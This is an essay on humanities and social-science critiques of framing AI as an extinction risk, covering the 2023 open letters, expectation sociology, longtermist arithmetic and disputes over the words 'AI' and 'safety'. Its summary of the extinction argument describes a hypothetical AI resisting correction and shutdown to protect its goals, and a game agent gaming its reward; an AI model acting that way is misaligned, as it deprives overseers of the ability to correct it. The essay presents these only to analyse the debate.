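# Humanities critiques of existential-risk framing in AI debates

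## What existential-risk framing is and who objects to it

Existential-risk framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a possible cause of human extinction, or of a catastrophe nearly as final, and ranks other questions about the technology below that one. It became common in politics and the press in 2023, and a loose group of scholars and writers, many from the humanities and social sciences, has objected to it since. Some of these critics think the danger is imaginary. Others take no position on the danger but object to the framing because it draws attention away from other harms, or because it brings authority and money to the people who build AI. Whether AI could end humanity is a separate question from what effects talking about it has, but critics sometimes conclude that the danger is unreal because the talk has bad effects, and defenders sometimes conclude that the talk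 is harmless because the danger is real.

### The terms, and the argument for extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers care about the second half of this definition. Toby Ord, for instance, includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia along with extinction. People arguing about AI tend to leave out this wider sense. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found writers on both sides switching between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without defining them, and limited itself to extinction because most of the discussion is about that.

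The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human intellectual ability in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition that appears in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). This excludes calculators and chess programs, however good they are.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what would solve it. If a newspaper blames a flood on heavy rain, readers will want better forecasts, but if it blames the same flood on building houses on a flood plain, they will want to know who approved the houses. Both reports may be accurate, so people can object to a frame without claiming that it is false. Many objections to existential-risk framing are of this kind.

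Those who argue that AI could cause human extinction describe two routes. In one, people use AI's expertise to kill. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a system designed to find medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The other route, which gets more attention, doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

The argument for existential risk from AI starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what one wants. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Developers who rewarded a software agent for points in a racing game got an agent that drove in circles collecting points and ignored the finish line. Certain sub-goals help with almost any goal: staying switched on, gathering resources, becoming more capable, and keeping the original goal unchanged. Bostrom calls this instrumental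 convergence. I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off a run of improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. If people then noticed that the system was pursuing the wrong goal and tried to correct it, the system would have reason to resist, because correction would threaten those sub-goals, and it would be better than they are at planning and persuasion. The argument doesn't require malice or consciousness, but it does require a badly chosen goal and advanced abilities to occur together, since people can simply turn off a system with a bad goal and modest abilities.

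### From a philosopher's book to a viral resignation

Bostrom set out the argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned that the long-term question was whether anyone could control AI at all. But AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, reports in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that American and European official documents from 2016 and 2021 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

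That changed in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and Risto Uuk, Swoboda's co-author, works there. The letter raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre 2024) reported more than 30,000 signatories.

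The first work in the letter's list of supporting research was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A stochastic parrot is a language model that strings together likely sequences of words without understanding what they mean. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. They traced the interest in hypothetical risks to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. They pointed instead to harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media,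 and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and holds them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people AI already affects, including immigrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems.

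Their charge that the letter addressed none of the current harms is too strong. The signatories mentioned propaganda, asked for liability when AI causes harm, and objected to "unelected tech leaders" making the decisions. They did not mention exploited workers or taken data.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence in which the signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 names, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers said they wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they also called it crucial to deal with the harm AI was already doing. But the sentence itself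 mentions only the risk of extinction from AI, and it was the sentence that politicians picked up. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated it that September.

Official interest declined in 2025, when speakers at the Paris AI summit dismissed existential risk as science fiction, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* However, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a resurgence that year, driven by two widely discussed publications. The subject came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned. His warning drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

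### Who the critics are and how they work

Bender teaches linguistics at the University of Washington. Alex Hanna, her co-author on the 2025 book *The AI Con*, is a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, became known in the 1980s for studying how people struggled with a photocopier described as intelligent. The philosopher Émile Torres writes about the history of ideas about human extinction and, with Gebru, coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven linked ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of general AI. Lauren Goodlad is a professor of English and comparative literature at Rutgers University who specialises in the Victorian period. Their allies from computing include Gebru, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, and Melanie Mitchell (no relation) of the Santa Fe Institute.

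Linguists and literary scholars contribute, first of all, close reading, which means attention to what a choice of words assumes. Bender gave an example on KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a radio podcast. People say that AI needs lots of data. If the sentence named the people involved, it would say that certain companies are amassing data because they want to build something, which raises the question of whether they should. Gebru and colleagues read the pause letter in the same way. They objected to the verb in the signatories' hope of giving society "a chance to adapt", because it treats companies' business plans as something beyond human control, like the weather. They also noticed a footnote that lists eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects. The footnote lists things society has halted, so the drafters were hardly recommending eugenics. But the drafters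 described a practice with many actual victims as potentially catastrophic, which is close to the habit of mind that Gebru and colleagues criticize.

Goodlad uses historical comparison in *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), a University of California Press interview. She explains why a Victorianist should study AI by pointing to what the nineteenth century produced: the statistical measurement of human beings (including eugenic rankings of intelligence), the enclosure of common land, speculative bubbles, and monopolies in railways, oil and steel. Legislators eventually curbed those monopolies, so a historian of the period has grounds to distrust anyone who calls the present concentration of power inevitable. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares AI doom with older prophecies of the end and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient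 anxieties". This is a bigger and shakier step than Goodlad's, because the resemblance is some evidence of where the stories come from but much weaker evidence about the machines. A new danger can be real even if it revives an old fear.

Sociologists also study the institutions involved, asking who pays for the research, who sits on the panels and whom reporters call. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and reported Margaret Mitchell's complaint that the pause letter promoted priorities and a narrative that benefit the institute's supporters. After Coxon's resignation, Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, was dismayed that journalists so rarely examined where the claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He quotes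 Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

None of these methods can measure what a machine can do, but they can help assess the extinction argument. That argument depends on ordinary words such as "goal" and, in practice, on guesses about how companies and governments will behave.

### Four claims inside the critique

Critics make at least four claims: that the risk is unfounded, that the frame narrows debate, that attention goes to the wrong things, and that the people raising the alarm benefit from it. Gebru and colleagues make all four on one page. They called the letter's powerful digital minds "imaginary". They wrote that such language "steers the discourse", and that it is dangerous to "distract ourselves" with utopia or apocalypse. They also described the academics enjoying the AI boom as largely dependent on Silicon Valley for money. Each claim needs its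 own evidence, even though they seem to support one another when presented together, and a person can accept any of them and reject the others.

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the risk is unfounded. He describes a language model as a fixed function with no inner life, and says that what researchers call its goals are regularities they observe in its output. He objects that the extinction argument treats those regularities as causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. A defender can reply that the argument needs only the behaviour, because a system that reliably acts to stay switched on will be hard to switch off, whatever we call that disposition. Even a reader who agrees with Seymour could think the pause letter harmless, or welcome it for the audits and liability rules it proposed. Someone can also reject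 the forecast without distrusting the person who makes it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus rejected extinction by 2030 but defended Coxon against personal attacks, and said he liked the way the warning exposed what people inside the laboratories think. Marcus also believes that the fixation on doom has made matters worse, but that is a separate claim that needs its own reasons.

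Critics can object that existential-risk framing narrows debate and still take the danger seriously. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that highly powerful AI carries long-term risks, but see "analytic weaknesses" in a debate driven by extreme positions. As the title shows, they also want attention moved to accountability. Someone who fears extinction could share the worry about narrowness without wanting the subject to get less attention, because a public that hears only about runaway machines may never ask about the commercial race that makes them more likely.

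The Brookings commentary illustrates the claim about misplaced attention. It treats the alignment problem (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) as real and unsolved, and says AI companies must eventually deal with it. But it recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Its argument depends partly on timing, not on anyone's motives. In July 2025 the commentary found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" in AI's ability to speed up AI research. Anyone who accepted the Brookings ranking in 2025 therefore has reason to revisit it.

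Another objection is that the people who warn of extinction gain from doing so. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings can double as advertising for the technology's power. They may still be correct, just as smoke alarm makers profit from warnings about a real danger. They may also be sincere. Seymour considers the prediction made by Coxon, and backed by a colleague, a fantasy, but he does not doubt either man's good faith. In September 2026 many people suspected Anthropic of fear marketing because the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The timing was a fair reason to look harder at the company's interests, but a poor reason to dismiss the prediction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, had been making it since 2023, when he left Google so that he could speak freely about it.

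## How predictions of catastrophe set the terms of debate

Critics who say that existential-risk framing narrows debate rely on an idea that sociologists developed while studying earlier technologies. The idea is that people act on predictions long before they can find out whether the predictions are true. Investors commit money and students choose careers because of what they expect to happen. If so, someone who gets a prediction accepted changes what people do now, even if the prediction later fails.

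### The sociology of expectations

Inventors usually need money before they have much to show for it. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) gave the example of clinical biotechnology companies, which had to keep investment coming for gene therapies that nobody had yet shown to be useful. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente had studied such promises in the early 1990s, and he later co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), which introduced a collection of research on them. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), these researchers hold that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true.

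*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how a vague promise about a possible world turns into specific requirements as people ask what the technology would have to do. The requirements justify a grant and a project, which protect the work for a while, and the results support a new and more definite promise. After several rounds, the gap between promise and product may shrink. Expectations can also rise and collapse, then grow again in the same or an altered form. Interest in AI extinction has followed roughly that path, from the open letters of 2023 through the dismissals at the Paris summit to the revival of 2026.

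Borup and Konrad also write that expectations contain a script, a set of roles that people are supposed to play in the future. In the pause letter, for instance, the laboratories' role was to stop and the governments' role was to enforce the pause.

Economists and sociologists use "performativity" for descriptions that help produce what they describe. The standard example is a bank run, in which depositors who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the idea to AI and criticizes many scenarios of AI catastrophe for omitting it. How a society fares with AI will depend partly on what people take AI to be, but the scenarios usually treat people as passive recipients of its effects.

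Someone who warns of extinction, unlike someone who promises a cure, wants people to act so that the prediction doesn't come true. If they succeed, the warning can later look like a false alarm. Warnings can also backfire. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that worry about this risk partly motivated many founders of AI laboratories. If fear of dangerous AI led people to start companies that build powerful AI, the warning helped create the conditions it warned about.

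### The agenda-setting argument

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (Burrell, 2023) gave a compact version of the critics' argument a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared. Burrell, director of research at Data & Society, took the phrase "proximate future" from a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who had noticed that technologists kept talking about a future that was about to arrive and so escaped responsibility for existing technology. Burrell thought a frightening proximate future works the same way as an appealing one, because it creates urgency and nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened.

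Written out as premises, and with some help from other critics, the argument looks like this:

1. Predictions of AI catastrophe change what politicians, funders and researchers do.
2. People who accept such a prediction tend to accept an account of the problem along with it, including who should solve it.
3. That account leaves out important things, especially the infrastructure AI runs on and the companies that own it.
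4. Nobody can check the prediction yet, and its urgency leaves little time to argue about it.
5. The stakes are supposed to be so large that every other question ranks lower.

The conclusion is that fairly few forecasters decide which questions about AI the public gets to discuss. Some of the premises are much stronger than others. Burrell also thinks the forecasts distract people from present harms, which is a separate claim because it depends on where their attention would otherwise have gone.

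### Whether the predictions have moved anyone

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already producing political "lock-in effects". Their European example begins in September 2023, when von der Leyen echoed the one-sentence statement on extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent people warning about loss of control, became chair of one of the working groups on the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

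The speech is good evidence that the warning reached the head of the Commission in under four months. The appointment is weaker evidence, since Bengio is among the most eminent researchers in the field and the Commission might have wanted him whatever he thought about extinction. Lock-in would mean that the warning changed some rule or budget, and Bareis and colleagues don't identify one in Europe. The main European law was already in progress. Burrell described the 2023 draft as concerned with copyright, privacy and uses of AI in policing, and the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still bans some police uses of AI.

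Their American evidence is mixed too. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have set up an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. This is agenda setting in the strict sense, because the people who feared catastrophe got legislators to take up their problem but did not get a law.

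Another of Bareis and colleagues' examples, the investor Marc Andreessen, opposes the existential-risk agenda. They say that he and fellow investor Peter Thiel helped move it to the centre of American policy through their ties to Vice President JD Vance. But Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, quote Andreessen saying that companies should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and complaining of "incorrect claims of AI risk". If he has influence in Washington, that is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction sets the terms of debate there.

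The first premise holds in a modest form. The predictions have reached powerful people and shaped what some of them debate. There is much less evidence that they have determined what governments do.

### The remedy that arrives with the warning

A phrase can favour one side of a debate without anyone saying anything false. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, retell research on the American recycling industry after the Second World War. People in the waste business spoke of "resource recovery", which covered both recycling materials and burning them. This favoured incineration by making the advantages of recycling hard to see. Supporters of recycling got others to say "resource recovery and recycling" instead, and the recycling industry grew quickly.

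Benthall looks for a similar effect in the extinction debate by taking apart the word "risk". Risk analysts often multiply three things: a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. In one popular scenario, somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. The direct hazard there is the virus, and AI comes in because it makes the virus cheaper to design. If such a virus is possible at all, somebody might eventually make it without AI, only later. Benthall concludes that anyone who is serious about this danger should urgently want stronger public health institutions, and liability rules for making such viruses by any method. The alarm is mostly about AI, however, and Benthall finds that odd, even as a supporter of AI regulation. (Benthall also finds "AI" too imprecise to name a hazard, an objection close to Lucy Suchman's about treating AI as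 a single "thing".)

A fair reply is that "later" could mean decades, which is the time public health institutions would need. If AI makes several kinds of weapon cheaper at once, it also makes sense to study the common cause as well as each weapon. The reply is weaker for the other route to extinction, in which AI itself takes over. Benthall points out that whether a machine could dominate humanity depends on how human domination has worked in the past, and on who pays for the machine's electricity and could cut it off. People who test language models have no special knowledge of those things, but describing the danger as an AI problem makes them and the companies that employ them seem like the obvious people to ask.

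Sociologists call the strongest form of this effect a "vanguard vision". *The Compulsory Imaginary* describes this as a picture of the future from the people closest to building it, who also claim the authority to say which futures are possible.

### What 81 papers took for granted

The most systematic test of the premise about what gets left out comes from Bareis and colleagues, who studied what authors have to assume to make an out-of-control AI seem plausible. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for combinations of AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 188 items after removing duplicates, and chose 110 for closer reading based on the abstracts. Of these, 81 met their criteria. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet.

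Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people. They moved from success on bounded tasks, such as winning at chess or Go or scoring well on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), to claims about intelligence in general. A considerable proportion tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or some other inner state. One author expected AI to develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Writers also tended to shift from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, without explaining how one would become the other.

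The recurring idea about growth was that AI capabilities would accelerate, perhaps so suddenly that people would have almost no time to react. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few dissenters in the sample, pointed to slowing improvement in computer hardware and falling research productivity. He asked for extraordinary evidence before anyone assumed a long period of accelerating growth.

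Predictions of catastrophe often came with probabilities. One paper put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%. Another speculated that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses seem precise and turn the people who offer them into "experts". They also think that readers who are told a measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a given percentage conclude that somebody ought to take it.

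Almost none of the papers discussed chips, data centres, investment or politics as conditions that AI would depend on. Thorstad mentioned physical and resource limits. Only Leggett's paper dealt explicitly with the interests and power of the big technology companies. Leggett argued that the corporate market already resembles a superintelligence, since it manipulates people very effectively in pursuit of a single goal, a return on capital.

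Bareis and colleagues give their frequencies in words ("almost no contribution") rather than numbers, so a reader can't tell two papers from six. The way they selected papers also partly explains their results. Someone who writes about the ownership of data centres has little reason to use the words "human extinction", and the study excluded papers that didn't focus on existential risk. Bareis and colleagues admit that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. They also left out the blogs, books and reports where, by their own account, most of the argument about AI risk takes place. This omission matters for the finding about consciousness. The usual argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't require a conscious machine, so a critic who refutes the claims about sentient machines in these journals hasn't refuted that argument.

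Even so, it is informative that academics who write about extinction in peer-reviewed journals so rarely ask who would own the AI or what it would run on. Bareis and colleagues go further and call these futures "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritise. That doesn't follow, because an author who ignored these conditions might have either overestimated or underestimated the risk. A shortage of chips or a financial crash would slow AI down, but a few rich companies racing one another would probably make it more dangerous.

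### Urgency, and what nobody can check

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues studied 31 blog posts, interviews, manifestos and papers written for a general audience, mainly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 13 came from AI enthusiasts, 10 from "catastrophists" and five from critics of both. The other three presented several views.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues take their theory from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who studied political words that refer to the future. "Socialism" named a movement towards a society that did not exist yet, and people used the word to help bring that society about. Koselleck measured such words by the distance between what people already know from experience and what they expect. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues think "AI" has become such a word. People use it to refer both to today's software and to a future that this software doesn't yet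 justify, and in doing so they recruit others for that future.

The authors found recurring assumptions about human nature, whether machines can act for themselves, markets and time. The assumptions about time affect agenda setting most directly. Both enthusiasts and catastrophists say that change is accelerating and that somebody must act at once. Democratic decisions are slow because citizens have to argue about what the problem is before they argue about solutions. In an emergency, people assume that "either one can think or one can act", a phrase the authors take from Elaine Scarry. Power then passes to whoever seems ready to respond, often the companies. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) similarly criticises stories of existential risk for favouring government by experts over wider democratic deliberation.

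Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also accuse catastrophists of determinism, the belief that only one future is possible. Their own quotations don't quite support this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic writers, made his prediction conditional: "If we go ahead on this everyone will die." People who demand a halt to AI development must think that a halt is possible. Bareis and colleagues make a better version of the objection, borrowed from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. He worried that readers who begin by granting that something might happen end up working out how to respond to it as though it were on its way.

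Both sides appeal to urgency. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues note that Gebru and her co-authors, replying to the pause letter, agreed that it was "time to act", but against exploitative companies. Politicians who rush give up democratic debate for nothing if the danger is distant, but waiting for the debate to finish could be the worse mistake if it is near. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues answer that the confident timelines lack a solid technical basis. But much of their evidence concerns GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and AI has improved so much since then that this evidence counts for little against short timelines.

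Burrell's claim that nobody can disprove these predictions is partly right. A prediction that AI will eventually kill everyone could only be confirmed too late to be useful, and surviving one year doesn't rule out doom in the next. But forecasters also predict earlier developments, which people can check. Burrell does so in the same article, contrasting Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete with a shortage of radiologists. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote heads of AI companies who gave AGI two to three years, or four to five, and people can check those forecasts once that time has passed. One of the papers that Bareis and colleagues cite, by Cremer and Whittlestone, has both early warning signs and "democratic governance of AI" in its title. Forecasters choose how specific to make their predictions of catastrophe, and critics can reasonably ask them for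 dates and warning signs.

### The arithmetic of future lives

The premise that everything else ranks lower can rest on a calculation. Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in 2013, and Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, goes through it. Suppose that humanity stays on Earth, with a population of one billion, for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that somebody can reduce the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^-2 and a millionth of that is 10^-8, so the expected gain is

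10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

Bostrom's calculation values a reduction in existential risk too small for anyone to notice at a hundred million lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one person from malaria. Saving a hundred million people at that price would cost $500 billion, so a donor who accepted Bostrom's calculation would choose the reduction in risk over bed nets if it cost any less. By this reasoning, almost no present harm would take priority over existential risk. Bostrom considered his figures conservative because they leave out settlements in space and minds that run on computers.

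Thorstad grants that future lives count and that one should multiply, but he finds fault with the multiplication, unlike the many people who reply that they owe nothing on this scale to people who may never exist. Bostrom's small number is a reduction in the risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Longtermists often put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. The seemingly tiny improvement is therefore a huge one, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

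If people can reduce only this century's risk, again by 10^-8, and every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction, then getting through this century secures, on average, five centuries of human life, including this one. With a billion lives in each century, that is five billion lives, so the reduction saves an expected 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

Thorstad similarly corrects a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of preventing biological catastrophes. In the version most favourable to such spending, each year of life saved cost between 13 cents and $5. Adding a 20% risk per century from all causes raised this to between $50 and $200. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so it is no longer clear which kind of spending is more cost-effective.

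Defenders of the large number, including Toby Ord, reply that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, after which the risk will fall almost to nothing and stay there. If so, surviving this century secures an enormous future. But the case for putting extinction first then depends on a forecast about the very distant future as well as the forecast about AI.

None of this helps a critic much if the risk is large. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. The expected number of deaths is 800 million, which is eight times Bostrom's figure and includes nobody who isn't already born. A chance of 1.25% would be enough to equal his hundred million. Shulman and Thornley apply similar reasoning to policy in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, arguing that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments already use justifies spending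 much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Concern about extinction can therefore be justified without longtermism, which some critics treat as the foundation of all such concern.

The 10% remains in dispute. Using the journal papers' figure of 0.05% reduces the expected deaths from 800 million to 4 million, so the result depends mostly on the chosen probability. The complaint by Bareis and colleagues about the authority of invented numbers is strongest here. The calculation also measures only how bad the danger is. To rank it against malaria, one would need to know how much a particular law or grant reduces the danger, which is harder to estimate than the danger itself.

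### Other frames select too

People who worry about extinction can answer that their critics have a frame as well. Presenting AI mainly as a cause of present harm draws attention to victims who can already be identified and wrongs that courts already recognise, and leaves out whatever has never happened before. *The Stories We Govern By* finds fatalism among these critics too, in work that makes the harms of AI seem so deeply rooted that governing it looks futile. According to Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, critics tend to see AI as a continuation of older discrimination and exploitation. The critics are often right, but familiar categories can fail badly in a new situation. Anthis and colleagues recall the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, in which the firefighters who died had stuck to their training and kept their equipment. The foreman dropped his tools and lit a second fire, which cleared a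 patch of ground where he could shelter while the main fire passed.

The critics can accept that every frame leaves something out and still object that the two sides have unequal means of getting their frame accepted, since the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed one of the statements. They can also ask which frame leaves out more of what people need to know. Bareis and colleagues offer a checklist for judging this, which includes whether an author raises questions of ownership and infrastructure and whether the author has an interest in drawing attention to AI. Both checks are also worth applying to the critics' own writing.

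The one-sentence statement on extinction mentions no company, worker or power station, but a warning this narrow can still be true. Adding those details would not by itself reduce the danger. It would help readers see where a government could intervene, because an advanced AI system needs chips, electricity and investors.

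## What the words "AI" and "humanity" leave out

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity treat AI as a single agent and humanity as a single victim. Some critics say that "AI" lumps together many different systems, which particular companies and governments choose to build and use, and that "humanity" lumps together people who face very different dangers.

### Suchman on AI as a "thing"

Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, observes that people on every side of the controversies over AI accept that it is a thing. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and someone who expects it to kill everyone agree that there is an "it" that will do something. Suchman argues that their dispute strengthens this shared belief, because each side has to talk as though AI were a single thing with powers of its own. She calls this "hardening of the categories", a phrase she borrows from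 the philosopher of science Helen Verran. It makes it easier to attract investment in the techniques that companies sell as AI. Critics can therefore help the industry by attacking AI if they don't question the category, whether they are warning about racist AI or about extinction.

In a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Suchman treats "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large datasets. She thinks the looser meaning survives through "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". Journalists, officials and members of the public who aren't sure what the term refers to assume that somebody else knows. Without denying that the techniques exist and are spreading, she wants people to ask where they are used and with what effects. A hospital manager considering software that predicts which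 patients need extra care can ask whether the predictions are any good, but may not know what to ask when the pressure is to "adopt AI".

Bender's (2026) description of the research field supports Suchman. Image processing, speech, planning and theorem proving each have their own researchers, conferences and journals. Work on these separate problems continues during AI winters, the slumps when "AI" goes out of fashion as an overall goal. But Bender's history also poses a difficulty for Suchman, because American and British funders made deep cuts after critical reports in 1966 and 1973, which shows that controversy doesn't always help AI's promoters. Both reports, however, did roughly what Suchman recommends. The American report examined machine translation in particular, and James Lighthill's British report split the field into three parts and judged them separately.

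Suchman's objection was stronger when each task had its own software. Today a single large model can translate, write programs, interpret photographs and prove theorems, and companies sell versions that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such a system can reasonably be called one thing. Someone who fears extinction can also drop the word "AI" and say that a company may soon build a system with certain abilities and lose control of it. This wording meets most of the objection and is just as alarming, and it is an improvement because a listener can ask which company is meant.

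### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The new term covers whatever federal law already defined as AI, namely a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, which on a plain reading includes a spam filter. Because the order changed the name without changing what it refers to, it offers a rough test of how much the word matters.

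The White House said that the new name, "super intelligence", "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had complained at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Politico's reporters described the change as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", a line quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Goddard, 2026).

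Trump's order fits Suchman's claim about vagueness, because officials made the technology sound more powerful without anyone having built anything. It also fits the argument of Garibay-Petersen and colleagues that people use "AI" for an imagined future as well as for today's software. The order goes further by naming today's software after the future kind. The older name was partly promotional too, since the computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.

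The new usage makes it harder to warn about superintelligence in the narrower sense. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, by which they meant one type of AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In the vocabulary that federal agencies must now use, that ban would also cover other AI, such as spam filters.

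The order gives less support to Suchman's claim that controversy strengthens belief in AI as one thing. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". He rejected the new label but left the category as it was, much as Suchman would predict. But Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". He responded to the controversy by separating one kind of system from the rest, which is what Suchman wants people to do. The new label hasn't fully caught on within the government. In December, Giella found a State Department page that described an initiative as an effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times further down. It is unknown whether the new name has attracted any investment, as Suchman's argument would predict.

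It may still affect the law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Wiley's lawyers expect the draft to build on a speech in which Kratsios argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

### Safety for whom?

"Safety" also has rival meanings, and people who use it differently often want to protect different people. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents whose definitions differ so much that a model could meet either one and not the other. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety meant preventing harm in ordinary use, including discrimination. In SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, it meant preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

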